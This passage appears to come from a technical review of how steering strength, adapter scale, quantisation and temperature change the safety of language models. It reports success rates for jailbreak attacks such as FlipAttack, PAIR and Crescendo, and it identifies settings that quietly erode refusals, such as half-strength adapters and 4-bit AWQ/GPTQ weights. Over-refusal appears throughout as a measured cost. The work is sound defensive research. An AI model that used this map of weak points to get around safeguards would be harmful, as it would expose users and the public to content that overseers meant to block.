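where λ is the strength and Δ is a matrix. To compute the matrix, they first collect activations from about 14,000 harmless prompts and find the directions in which these activations have almost no component. The matrix responds only to those directions, so Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts. A regression then fits the matrix so that Δh is close to the refusal vector for 2,000 malicious prompts. Raising λ therefore has a large effect on malicious prompts and, ideally, almost none on harmless ones.

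At its default strengths, AlphaSteer blocks most attacks with little loss of usefulness. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the average refusal rate across seven kinds of attack from 49% to 93%, while the average score on four tests of usefulness stayed at 67. A fixed refusal vector stopped every attack but cut usefulness to 29, and the model answered only 4% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 91% under AlphaSteer. When Sheng and colleagues varied the strengths, usefulness fell as the fixed vector blocked more attacks but stayed roughly level under AlphaSteer. This supports the claim that AlphaSteer works over a wider range of strengths, at least up to the strengths they tested.

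The lower end of that range depends on the attack. The next table gives the share of attacks that Llama-3.1-8B refused at different strengths. AdvPrompter adds persuasive text to a harmful request, and the three versions of FlipAttack scramble the request.

| Strength λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 (default) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter | 61% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
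| FlipAttack, FCS | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 49% | 99% |
| FlipAttack, FCW | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 84% |
| FlipAttack, FMM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 88% | 100% |

A deployer could cut the steering strength to a fifth of its default and lose almost no protection against AdvPrompter. But lowering the default by a tenth would raise FlipAttack's success rate from 16% to 82% on one version and from 1% to 51% on another. A test that used only AdvPrompter would greatly understate how much protection depends on steering strength.

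Sheng and colleagues used greedy decoding, which can make such a switch look more abrupt and more complete than it would with sampling. If the model only narrowly refuses a scrambled prompt at λ = 0.5, it could still comply in a sizeable share of samples at a temperature of 1. The sweep also ends at the default strength, so it doesn't show how much further a deployer could raise it to add a safety margin.

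The default steering strengths differ between models: 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.14 for Gemma-2-9B. Without strengths expressed relative to activation size, it is impossible to tell whether Gemma's default is lower because the model needs weaker steering or because its steering vector is longer relative to its activations.

AlphaSteer's usefulness also depends on the harmless prompts used to build its matrix. Reducing their number from 14,000 to 3,000 lowered the average usefulness score on Llama from 67.3 to 52.9. Leaving out all the mathematics prompts did much less harm, with accuracy on GSM8K staying at 84% on Llama and falling from 95% to 91% on Qwen.

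Other selective methods can fail badly on an unfamiliar topic. Sheng and colleagues tested one that adds a refusal vector only when a prompt's activations resemble those of harmful prompts. All three models scored 0% on mathematics with this method, because its threshold misclassified mathematics problems as harmful.

#### BarrierSteer

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, correct the activations only when a classifier detects a problem. Their system, BarrierSteer, trains small neural networks to give each activation a safety score b, positive for safe and negative for unsafe. The training data are activations from responses that another classifier has labelled. As the language model writes, the software checks the activation at each token. If b is negative, it changes the activation's movement u since the previous token by the smallest amount that satisfies

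∇b · u + αb ≥ 0,

where ∇b points in the direction in which the score rises fastest and α is the strength.

This α does not scale a vector, so its values can't be compared with those of a or λ. Because b is negative, the condition moves the activation back towards safety, and a larger α moves it faster. A steering vector has no effect at zero strength, but at α = 0 the software would still block any movement that lowers the score. The matched control therefore has to be the model without BarrierSteer.

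Tran and colleagues tested a range of α values on four models under greedy decoding. The table shows the results for Ministral-8B. The standard attacks use the same nine methods that supplied the training data, but with new harmful requests. The adaptive attack optimises its prompts against the defended model.

| Strength α | Standard attack success | Adaptive attack success | Over-refusal | GSM8K accuracy |
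|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 51.2% | 74.0% | 20.4% | 64.2% |
| 0.001 | 18.2% | 74.4% | 15.8% | 64.6% |
| 0.01 | 8.6% | 61.3% | 15.5% | 53.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 19.6% | 21.0% | 62.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 11.3% | 68.3% | 10.3% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 7.3% | 57.9% | 5.8% |

At a steering strength of 0.1 the intervention works well, but at 0.2 over-refusal more than triples and the model can barely do mathematics. Measuring only attack success would miss this damage, because attack success falls steadily as strength increases up to 1. The averages at high strengths also hide large differences between runs. At 0.2, the standard deviation of the over-refusal rate is 24 points, so some of the separately trained barrier networks did much more damage than others.

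The useful range of steering strengths differs greatly between the four models. It is wide on Llama-2-7B, where a strength of 0.1 cuts adaptive attack success from 72% to 1.6% and raises over-refusal only from 41.6% to 43.4%. Even at a strength of 1, over-refusal is 49.1%. On Qwen2-1.5B, over-refusal rises from 29.4% to 60.1% between strengths of 0.01 and 0.1. On Gemma-2-9B, adaptive attack success is 70% without the intervention and between 53% and 73% at every strength tested. The 53% result varied by 23 points between runs, so there is no clear benefit against adaptive attacks at any strength, although standard attack success is zero from 0.01 upwards.

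Qwen2-1.5B also lost much of its GSM8K accuracy at every strength. Accuracy was 24.9% without the intervention, 13.0% at a strength of 0.001 and 7.3% at a strength of 1. Three other steering methods in the same comparison reduced it to between 12% and 13%, so the shared test set-up may have caused part of the drop.

Tran and colleagues state that their main comparison uses a steering strength of α = 0.01. However, only the Qwen figures in that comparison match the sweep results for 0.01, while those for Ministral, Llama and Gemma match the results for 0.1. A deployer who ran Ministral at the stated 0.01 would face an adaptive attack success rate of 61.3% instead of 19.6%. Running Qwen at 0.1 would double its over-refusal, so no single value works well on both models.

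Results for AlphaSteer, and for BarrierSteer on Llama-2-7B, suggest that intervening mainly on harmful inputs can widen the range of useful steering strengths. The range still has limits, which depend on the model and the attack.

### Vectors for other behaviours

Deployers also steer models for purposes unrelated to safety, such as changing their personality, and this can weaken refusals. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, built vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, then measured attack success in seven scenarios, from plain harmful requests to optimised attacks. The table shows average attack success at a coefficient of 1, along with results for two attempts to repair the vectors.

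| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, refusal direction removed | Steered, learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

If these vectors were safety interventions, their average safety gains would be −10.5, −17.8 and −11.0 points. In the worst combination of behaviour and attack on Llama, steering raised attack success to 51.2%, while the highest rate for any attack without steering was 4.7%. Even the corrigibility vector, which should make a model more willing to accept correction, raised attack success on Llama by 18 points on average.

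The harm grew with steering strength. On Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated attack, rose by 10 points at a coefficient of 0.5, 37 points at 1 and 48 points at 1.5. Negative coefficients mostly made the two Qwen models safer. On Llama, however, AutoDAN's success rate rose in both directions, by 24 points at −1.5 and 30 points at 1.5, so reversing a harmful vector does not reliably make it protective.

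A vector for another behaviour may reduce refusals because it partly points against the directions that the model uses to refuse. Removing the refusal direction from the vector helped only a little. Li and Kasneci instead searched for a single direction whose removal from the vector restores refusals, while limiting both the change in the vector's intended effect and any increase in over-refusal. Removing that direction brought attack success below the unsteered level on both Qwen models and to within a point of that level on Llama. On average, the modified vectors had 88% to 113% of their original effect, depending on the model.

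The repair also held at strengths not used in the search. Li and Kasneci ran the search at coefficients of ±0.5, or ±0.25 for the largest model, and tested the result up to ±1.5. No attack's rate rose more than five points above its unsteered rate at any tested strength, even though three of the attacks were also new.

A steering vector's similarity to the refusal direction is not enough to predict the damage it will do. In Raj's tests at equal relative strength, the similarity between two steering vectors correlated only weakly with how one behaviour changed when Raj steered the other (a rank correlation of 0.29), and it barely predicted the size of the change. Deployers who add a steering vector therefore need to measure attack success again at the strength they plan to use.

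### Incoherent output counted as safe

A high steering strength, like a high temperature, can lower the harm rate simply by garbling the output. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, using vectors from models that had learned a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code. These vectors led the steered model to give harmful answers even on unrelated topics. The harm rate included only answers that were both harmful and reasonably coherent. As the steering strength increased, this rate rose and then fell as the output degenerated.

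With a curve like this, the same low harm rate can occur at a low strength, where the model behaves almost normally, and at a high one, where it hardly works. Suppose a heavily steered model gives harmful answers to 5% of attacks, refuses 15% and writes gibberish for the other 80%. Its attack success rate is 5%, the same as if it had refused the other 95%, but a quarter of its readable responses are harmful. If a deployer lowered the strength until the text made sense again, attack success could rise well above 5%.

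Even a judge that looks for refusals may score incoherent text as safe. Sheng and colleagues say their main judge, GPT-4o, accepts a response as safe only if the model explicitly refuses. By that standard, Llama with the fixed refusal vector stopped 100% of an attack that hides requests in encoded text. Yet the example response they print for this attack decodes to a string of broken phrases. Either the example comes from outside the scored set or the judge counted gibberish as a refusal.

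The measured safety gain also depends on the judge. On another attack that uses coded text, GPT-4o rated none of the unsteered Llama model's responses safe, while Llama-Guard-3-8B, which checks for harmful content, rated all of them safe. Across the seven attacks, AlphaSteer's safety gain was 43 points with GPT-4o as judge and 28 with Llama Guard. Most of the difference came from the unsteered baseline (H0). Llama Guard rated many of the unsteered model's non-refusals safe because they contained nothing it classified as harmful.

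Counting refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers and broken text separately avoids most of this ambiguity. Answers that never end should count as broken text. If Raj's seven endless answers from Llama 3.1 had stayed in the results, 29% of the responses in that condition would have counted as broken.

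## Adapter scale

A safety adapter, unlike a steering vector, has a natural strength, which is the scale used in training. The deployer can still run the adapter at another scale, by choice or by accident.

### The arithmetic of a low-rank adapter

A layer of a language model multiplies its input h by a large matrix of weights, W. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, multiplied by a scale s:

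(W + s × BA) h.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16. In Lowet and Kurzeja's main test model, each adapted matrix contains about 10.5 million numbers, and the rank-4 adapter for it contains 26,624. Training adjusts A and B while the scale stays fixed. Afterwards, the deployer can multiply BA by any number.

Software often builds part of the multiplier into the adapter. By a common convention, the layer uses

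W + s × (alpha/r) × BA,

where alpha is a constant that the developer chooses before training. With this factor included, s = 1 is the scale at which the adapter was trained. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, use an alpha of 32 and a rank of 16, so the factor is 2. Lowet and Kurzeja multiply BA by the scale alone, which amounts to a factor of 1.

Moving an adapter between programs, or combining it with another, can therefore change its strength even if s stays the same. The table shows how this would affect an adapter trained with an alpha of 32 and a rank of 16.

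| What the software does | Factor applied | Strength relative to training |
|---|---|---|
| Applies alpha/r, as in training | 2 | 100% |
| Omits the factor | 1 | 50% |
| Applies alpha without dividing by r | 32 | 1,600% |
| Stacks the adapter with another of rank 16, but keeps alpha at 32 | 1 | 50% |

The case in the last row can occur because stacking two adapters adds their ranks. Lowet and Kurzeja's combined adapters, for example, each consist of two rank-4 adapters and so have rank 8. With an adapter at 16 times its trained strength, a model would probably write obvious nonsense. At half strength, it would load normally and write fluent text, and the deployer might never notice that some of the protection was missing.

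Software can also add the scaled change to W permanently. This merging removes the extra computation but leaves the deployer with no scale to adjust.

### Below and beyond the trained scale

When the adapter scale s is 0, the model is the matched control, and when s is 1, it is the trained model. Values between 0 and 1 give a model partway between the two, and values above 1 extrapolate beyond anything tested in training. A negative s reverses the adapter's change to the weights.

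Doubling s doubles every number in the weight change, but it need not double the effect on behaviour. One reason is that adapted layers feed into each other. If D stands for BA in each layer, two adapted layers in a row, with nothing between them, compute

(W₂ + sD₂)(W₁ + sD₁) = W₂W₁ + s(W₂D₁ + D₂W₁) + s²D₂D₁.

The last term grows with the square of s, and with six such layers there would be a term in s to the sixth power. Suppose each adapted layer multiplies some signal by 1 + 0.3s. At s = 1, one layer multiplies the signal by 1.3 and six layers multiply it by 4.8. At s = 3, those factors are 1.9 and 47. Real networks have other operations between these layers, which can dampen or amplify the growth. Sampling adds another nonlinearity, since the probability of complying is not proportional to the difference between the scores for refusing and complying.

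In *LARA*, Ekin, Choi and Jie (2026) tested adapters beyond the scale used in training. Their adapters add a low-rank correction to the activations passed between layers instead of changing the weights, but the scale works the same way. They trained two adapters on Python code for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one with modules at six layers and the other with a single module. The table gives perplexity on similar held-out material (lower is better).

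| Scale | Six modules | One module |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.34 | 5.34 |
| 0.5 | 2.01 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 1.96 |
| 1.5 | 2.49 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 7.31 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 219.37 | 5.51 |

Half the trained scale gave about nine-tenths of the improvement. At twice the trained scale, the six-module adapter made the model worse at predicting code than it was with no adapter. The single module didn't lose its benefit until a scale of 3. Ekin and colleagues suspect that the overshoot accumulates across modules, as in the arithmetic above, although the six-module adapter also has six times as many parameters.

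These figures describe how well a small model predicts code, and a harm rate might follow a different curve. Training minimised prediction error at a scale of 1, so the lowest perplexity was likely to be near 1. A safety adapter's harm rate need not be lowest there and, as with steering, could keep falling at higher scales even as the text becomes incoherent.

Ekin and colleagues also claim that adapters in the weights offer no comparable control at inference time. That is true of a merged adapter, but Lowet and Kurzeja varied the scale of an unmerged one.

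### Constitutional adapters

#### Two corpora and a subtraction

Lowet and Kurzeja first trained adapters on refused harmful requests and successful jailbreaks, but these adapters generalised poorly to new jailbreaks. They then switched to documents that contain no attacks. Claude Opus 5 extracted principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, invented situations that put pressure on each principle, wrote and revised a document for each situation, and scored the results. The final corpus had about 18,000 documents and 45 million tokens. Most of the documents were stories about an AI character who behaves well, and about 2,000 were conversations in which an assistant gives advice on a hard choice.

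The control corpus came from nearly the same process, but its source was an invented handbook on careful work. Its documents cover subjects such as gardening and home repair and leave out ethics. The adapters for the two corpora started from identical values, and the combined layer uses

W + s × (B₁A₁ − B₂A₂),

where B₁A₁ comes from the constitution and B₂A₂ from the control. The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever the two corpora share, such as the style of machine-written documents.

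Another version acts on activations. At every layer, it adds a learned vector whose length depends on the current activation. Its difference version subtracts the control's vector from the constitution's. The method is therefore a form of steering with a trained scale.

The main test model was Qwen3.5-4B. Lowet and Kurzeja trained the adapters on the base model, the version before chat training, and then applied them unchanged to the chat model. A scale of 1 was therefore the scale used in training on the base model, and it was not guaranteed to suit the chat model that users would interact with.

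#### Results at the default strength

The tests included four fixed ways of rewriting a harmful request, a random search over 75 variants of each request, and PAIR, in which an attacker model refines its prompt after seeing the replies. In Crescendo and ActorAttack, the attacker works towards the harmful request over several turns. The table gives the attack success rate of the matched control, then the safety gain in percentage points. Figures for the trained interventions are averages over three training runs.

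| Attack | Control | Refusal steering | Constitution adapter alone | Difference adapter | Difference, activation version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rewrites (average of four) | 34.9% | 24.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 23.4 |
| Best of 75 variants | 76.1% | 51.8 | 49.8 | 63.1 | 47.4 |
| PAIR | 44.3% | 40.6 | 25.3 | 41.2 | 30.5 |
| Crescendo | 99.2% | 8.3 | 10.6 | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| ActorAttack | 95.0% | 6.9 | 18.0 | 36.2 | 44.0 |

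The difference adapter's largest advantage over refusal steering was on the two multi-turn attacks, although one of them, Crescendo, still succeeded about three-quarters of the time against the adapter. Safety instructions in the system prompt, which have no scale to adjust, reduced the success of those two attacks by only 1 to 5 points.

The control adapter's effect on behaviour can be far from proportional to its scale. Used alone at a scale of 1, it weakened the model's defences against most of the single-turn attacks, and PAIR's success rate rose from 44% to about 99%. Lowet and Kurzeja found that a scale of −1 generally weakened the defences too, whereas a proportional effect would have strengthened them. Similarly, Li and Kasneci found that steering Llama in either direction could help an attack.

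The effects of the two adapters don't add up either. Subtracting a control adapter that does damage whether added or subtracted on its own roughly doubled the constitution adapter's gain on the multi-turn attacks. Lowet and Kurzeja propose that both adapters absorb the style of the synthetic documents, which pulls the model away from its normal behaviour, and that the subtraction removes this shared pull. This fits their results, but they did not test it by varying the documents' style.

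#### The strength sweeps

Lowet and Kurzeja tested both difference versions at strengths of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25. For refusal steering, they tried 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5 and chose 0.3 because it gave the best defence at an acceptable level of over-refusal. The refusal vector has a length of 3.29, so this strength adds a vector about one unit long. They chose it on the same tests they used to report results, which if anything favours refusal steering in the comparison.

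On multi-turn attacks, the difference adapter offered a better trade-off between defence and over-refusal than refusal steering at every strength tested. The activation version gave better multi-turn defence only at strengths of 1 and above, where over-refusal was also higher.

This comparison measures usefulness only by the model's willingness to answer harmless requests. At a strength of 1, the difference adapter also reduced accuracy on a coding test by about 21 points, from 45.8%, and on a tool-use test by 14 points, from 78.3%. Refusal steering reduced them by about two points and one point, respectively. If usefulness were measured by coding ability, neither method would be better on both measures. Lowet and Kurzeja did not run the ability tests at other strengths, so it is unclear how much coding ability a lower strength would restore.

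The 10 to 18 point rise in over-refusal at default strength is an average over two sets of harmless prompts. On the harder set, the chat model refused 76% of prompts without any intervention, which left little room for an increase. On the easier set it refused 5%, and the difference adapter raised this by 7 to 35 points, depending on the training run.

The training runs differed only in random seed, but they produced noticeably different interventions at the same nominal strength. The next table shows over-refusal averaged across the two prompt sets and safety gain averaged across the two multi-turn attacks, both in percentage points.

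| Training run | Adapter: rise in over-refusal | Adapter: safety gain | Activation version: rise in over-refusal | Activation version: safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 24 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 25 | 14 | 32 |
| 3 | 24 | 41 | 25 | 41 |

The third run was the safest and refused the most harmless requests, which resembles the effect of a higher scale. A frontier measured on one adapter may therefore not apply to another trained on the same data and used at the same scale. A developer who retrains an adapter needs to repeat the sweep.

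Lowet and Kurzeja also tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, with one training run each, and found somewhat smaller and more variable effects. On Llama, the activation version produced degenerate text in tests where the model acts as an email agent, so even the strength used in training can fall outside the useful range.

Lowet and Kurzeja did not test attacks optimised against the adapter itself. PAIR and the multi-turn attacks respond to what the model writes, but the attacker has no access to the adapter's weights. This matches the use they have in mind, where an API provider controls the scale and raises it when a monitor flags a user. The tests provide little evidence about open-weight models, where an attacker could study the adapter or switch it off. The sweeps also did not cover raising the scale partway through a conversation, when the earlier turns would come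 from a less protected model.

### A rule for accepting a scale

*Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (Liu, Qian and Chen, 2026) gives a rule for choosing the scale of adapters that improve reasoning. The rule limits how much existing ability the model loses, but it does not limit harm.

The candidate scales are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. For each nonzero scale, Liu and colleagues take the problems that the original model solved and measure the share that the adapted model now fails. They calculate an upper confidence bound on this share, using problems set aside for the purpose and correcting for the fact that they are testing four scales. A scale s passes only if the bound is at most 10% at s and at every smaller nonzero scale tested:

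max u(t) ≤ 0.10, over all tested t with 0 < t ≤ s,

where u(t) is the upper bound at scale t. The rule picks the largest scale that passes, or zero if none does.

Suppose the bounds at the four nonzero scales are 6%, 12%, 9% and 8%. The largest scale with an acceptable bound is 1, but Liu and colleagues' rule selects 0.25 because 0.5 fails. This caution is useful when a deployer might later turn the scale down, since every lower tested value has also passed, though the rule can't cover the values between them.

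The rule set the scale to 1 for 17 of the 24 trained adapters, 0.75 for six and 0.5 for one. It reduced the number of adapters with a measured loss above 10% from four to one, and the remaining one lost 10.11% on the final test. The benefit over the simpler policy of fixing the scale at 0.75 was small. Accuracy was 0.38 points higher on average, and the confidence interval included zero.

Applying the same rule to harm would give the wrong answer for a safety adapter. At a scale of 0.25 the adapter may do very little, so if the unprotected model exceeds the harm limit, the smallest scale probably will too. The rule would then set the scale to zero, which removes the protection. Harm requires the reverse order, in which a scale passes only if every larger tested scale also passes. Liu and colleagues' order still suits over-refusal and loss of ability, which usually grow with the scale. Using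 both orders would give a lower limit for harm and an upper limit for over-refusal and loss of ability, and there may be no scale that satisfies both.

### Different scales for different parts

Using one scale for a whole adapter can be imprecise, because raising it increases useful and harmful changes together. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues studied adapters trained to follow detailed instructions, with unsafe examples making up 5% of the training data. On Llama-3.2-3B, training raised the instruction-following score from 73.6% to 83.0%, but also attack success from 2.7% to 60.6%.

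The RESTA method repairs such a model by adding a safety vector to its weights. At a scale of 0.5, it cut attack success to 5.2%, but instruction-following fell to 66.5%, below its level before training. The comparison used only this scale, so a smaller one might have given a better balance between safety and instruction-following.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues instead split the adapter's weight change into four parts. They compare it with the change that the model's developer made during alignment training, and keep the part that overlaps with the main directions of that change on both the input and the output side. They multiply each of the other parts by

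1/(1 + λ),

where λ is larger when that part is large relative to the overlapping one. A part with λ = 1, for example, keeps half its size. Attack success fell to 1.7%, and instruction-following stayed at 79.2%. The comparison did not include the original adapter at a uniformly lower scale. Without that control, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from treating the parts separately and how much from making the adapter weaker overall.

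### A gate that sets the scale for each prompt

*CLEAR* (2026) varies the scale between prompts instead. Before the model responds, a small network called a gate takes the model's activations on the prompt, computed with the safety adapter switched off, and outputs a score g between 0 and 1. The model then generates the whole response with the weights W + g × (alpha/r) × BA. Training teaches the gate to score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones, while the adapter learns safe responses to the harmful prompts.

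The next table compares the gated adapter with a separately trained adapter of the same rank that is always on. All tests used greedy decoding.

| Model and intervention | Attack success | Over-refusal | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, always on | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, gated | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, none | 9.5% | 4.8% | 46.5% |
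| Gemma-2-2B, always on | 1.0% | 4.4% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, gated | 0.0% | 9.6% | 41.6% |

On Llama, the gate preserved most of the model's mathematical ability with almost no loss of safety. On Gemma, it preserved less, and over-refusal was more than twice as high as with the adapter always on. The gated and always-on adapters had different training objectives, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the gate. Running the gated adapter at several fixed scales would isolate it, but *CLEAR* does not report that experiment.

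On four Qwen2.5 models, the gate's average score for harmful prompts was only 0.07 to 0.24 higher than for harmless ones, but attack success still fell to 2% or less on all four. This may be because the adapter trained with the gate's scores already applied, so it could learn to work at whatever scale harmful prompts usually received. Unlike an ordinary adapter, it was not trained at a single scale.

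With a gate, the safety of each response depends on a classifier as well as the adapter. If the classifier gives a harmful prompt a low score, the adapter provides little protection. According to the paper, this may happen with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Its adaptive test doesn't show how often this happens, because the attack altered the model's internal activations directly, with an additional defence switched on, and did not search for harmful prompts that the gate would score as harmless.

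## Precision, serving and reasoning settings, and how settings combine

Refusal training, steering vectors and adapters all act through a model's weights and activations, which deployers often store at lower precision than the developer used in testing. Deployers also choose how many requests a server processes together and, with many recent models, whether and how long the model reasons before answering. They usually make these choices to save money or time.

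### Rounding the weights and the cache

Developers commonly release model weights as 16-bit numbers, such as FP16. Quantisation rounds the weights to a smaller set of values. Suppose a group of weights runs from −0.8 to 0.7. Four bits allow 16 values, spaced 0.1 apart, so a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Eight bits allow 256 values, so the same weight becomes about 0.235. Rounding to four bits cuts the memory for a model with seven billion weights from about 14 gigabytes to about 3.5.

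GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, supports several levels of rounding, from Q8_0 (about eight bits per weight) down to Q2_K. The GPTQ and AWQ methods use a sample of text to decide how to round, so two 4-bit copies of the same model can have different weights.

The key-value cache stores activations so that a language model doesn't have to recompute them at every step. These activations are the keys and values that each layer computes for every token so far. A token's key helps determine how much later tokens attend to it, and its value holds the information passed to them. The cache grows with the length of the conversation. A deployer can quantise it without quantising the weights.

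### How rounding tips a refusal

Suppose rounding lowers g, the lead of "refuse" over "comply" in the two-option example, by 0.2. Under greedy decoding, the model still refuses a prompt with g = 4, but it goes from always refusing to always complying on one with g = 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the same shift raises compliance on the second prompt only from 47.5% to 52.5%. A greedy test therefore exaggerates the effect of rounding on borderline prompts.

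Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives an approximate rule for how often the most probable token changes:

flip rate ≈ ρ × E|Δg| / 2.

Here ρ is the density of cases with a lead close to zero, and E|Δg| is the average size of the shift. We multiply by one half because only shifts towards the boundary can change the choice. If 10% of prompts have leads spread evenly between 0 and 1, and rounding moves g by 0.4 on average, about 2% of prompts flip.

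Felicio tested 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models on ordinary text. At positions where the top two tokens were close, the alterations narrowed the top token's lead about as often as they widened it. If refusals behaved the same way, changes in opposite directions could largely cancel out in the average attack success rate, as they can with temperature. But Felicio measured choices between ordinary tokens, and refusals might behave differently.

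### Precision and temperature together

In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine instruction-tuned models from six families at three precisions (FP16, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ) and six temperatures from 0 to 1. They collected 2,000 responses for each of 161 configurations, about 322,000 in total, and six judge models labelled them.

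Four-bit weights left attack success unchanged or lowered it in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the model with the weakest initial safety, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature mainly affected consistency. At T = 1, decision flips reached 53.0% in the worst case, even where average attack success changed only modestly. Larsen found the same pattern.

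#### What an interaction is

Two settings interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Suppose a model has the following attack success rates (the numbers are invented).

| | Greedy | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 10% | 14% |
| 4-bit weights | 16% | ? |

Quantisation alone adds 6 points and temperature alone adds 4. If the effects are additive, the missing rate is 20%. A rate of 17% would be sub-additive, because the two changes together do less than their sum, and a rate of 30% would be super-additive. The interaction is the departure from the sum:

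I = H(4-bit, T = 1) − H(4-bit, greedy) − H(16-bit, T = 1) + H(16-bit, greedy).

I is zero in the additive case, −3 points in the sub-additive case and +10 points in the super-additive one.

Prasad and Pal's Compound Degradation Index likewise measures whether quantisation and temperature do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. Negative values mean they do less. The index ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, so the two settings mostly did not compound. On the same scale as I, these extremes would be 19.5 points less harm than the sum predicts and 4.5 points more.

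A negative interaction does not make the combination safe, as the two-option model shows. Suppose that quantisation lowers g by 1 on every prompt.

| Prompts | 16-bit, greedy | 4-bit, greedy | 16-bit, T = 1 | 4-bit, T = 1 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g falls from 0.5 to −0.5 | 0% | 100% | 37.8% | 62.2% | −75.5 points |
| g falls from 4 to 3 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 4.7% | +2.9 points |
| 10% of the first kind, 90% of the second | 0% | 10.0% | 5.4% | 10.5% | −4.9 points |

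The borderline prompts produce the negative interaction. Under greedy decoding, the quantised model complies with all of them, and sampling then brings back some refusals. In the mixed set the interaction is still negative, but 4-bit weights with T = 1 have the highest attack success of the four combinations. To judge how safe that combination is, a deployer needs its harm rate as well as the index.

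Prasad and Pal's main results also describe the models as released, so they concern H1, the harm rate with the intervention. The interaction between settings in the safety gain is the control's interaction minus the treated model's. Even if the settings had additive effects on the treated model, their combined effect on the safety gain could be worse than the sum of their separate effects if they interacted in the control.

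The combined effect of precision and temperature can also depend on the model. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), switching from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.6 raised the accuracy of a 2-bit Qwen3-32B from 60.6% to 65.0% and reduced endless loops. A 2-bit Qwen3-8B stayed at 16% to 17% accuracy at both temperatures, and almost all its responses looped or ran to the length limit. A little randomness apparently helps a model that quantization has only partly damaged. It could also raise the measured harm rate, since a model that stops looping can finish a harmful answer.

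### Refusals lost at unchanged quality

An audit from the same month as Prasad and Pal's study was much less reassuring. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) asked whether a deployer can skip safety tests on a quantised model if its output quality holds up. The audit covers 51 combinations of model and format, drawn from six models of up to about seven billion parameters. These include up to seven GGUF levels per model and 11 four-bit AWQ or GPTQ versions.

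Kadadekar calls a row a hidden danger if quality falls by no more than 2 points while refusal of harmful requests falls by at least 10 points. Nine rows met this definition, with refusal losses of 12 to 68 points. The table shows these nine and a tenth (Mistral 7B at Q2_K) that narrowly missed the quality limit. A dash means no row for that model and format is on the list.

| Model | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit | GGUF |
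|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −61.8 | −68.2 | −13.6 (Q3_K_S) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −22.7 | −20.9 | – |
| Mistral 7B | −15.9 | −12.3 | −11.4 (Q2_K) |
| Phi-2 | – | −55.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | – | – | −12.3 (Q2_K) |

The AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B are missing because their quality also collapsed, so an ordinary quality test would have caught them. Across the whole matrix, each quality measure was positively related to each safety measure in some models and negatively in others, so no quality score could stand in for a safety test.

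The number of bits does not explain these losses. 4-bit GGUF (Q4_K_M) changed refusal, as scored by a judge model, by at most 2.7 points in any model, while AWQ changed it by up to 57 points and GPTQ by up to 51.

The judge's figures are also smaller than some of the losses in the table. The largest judged change for any Q3_K_S row was 8.2 points, so the Llama 3.2 1B row in that format would fall below the 10-point threshold on this measure. The large AWQ and GPTQ losses are harder to dismiss. Claude Sonnet 4, as a second judge, relabelled 11,470 responses and agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them. Its labels did not change any of the ten classifications.

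The refusal direction inside the models did not reveal the damage either. It stayed almost parallel to the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.97, in every quantised version that Kadadekar probed. The wording of refusals was more informative, because models that lost refusals tended to open their responses in more varied ways. A score built from such changes flagged all ten rows, but Kadadekar fitted it on the same matrix, so it needs recalibrating before it is used elsewhere.

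### Cache quantisation

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, kept the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the cache. They tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. Their main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance.

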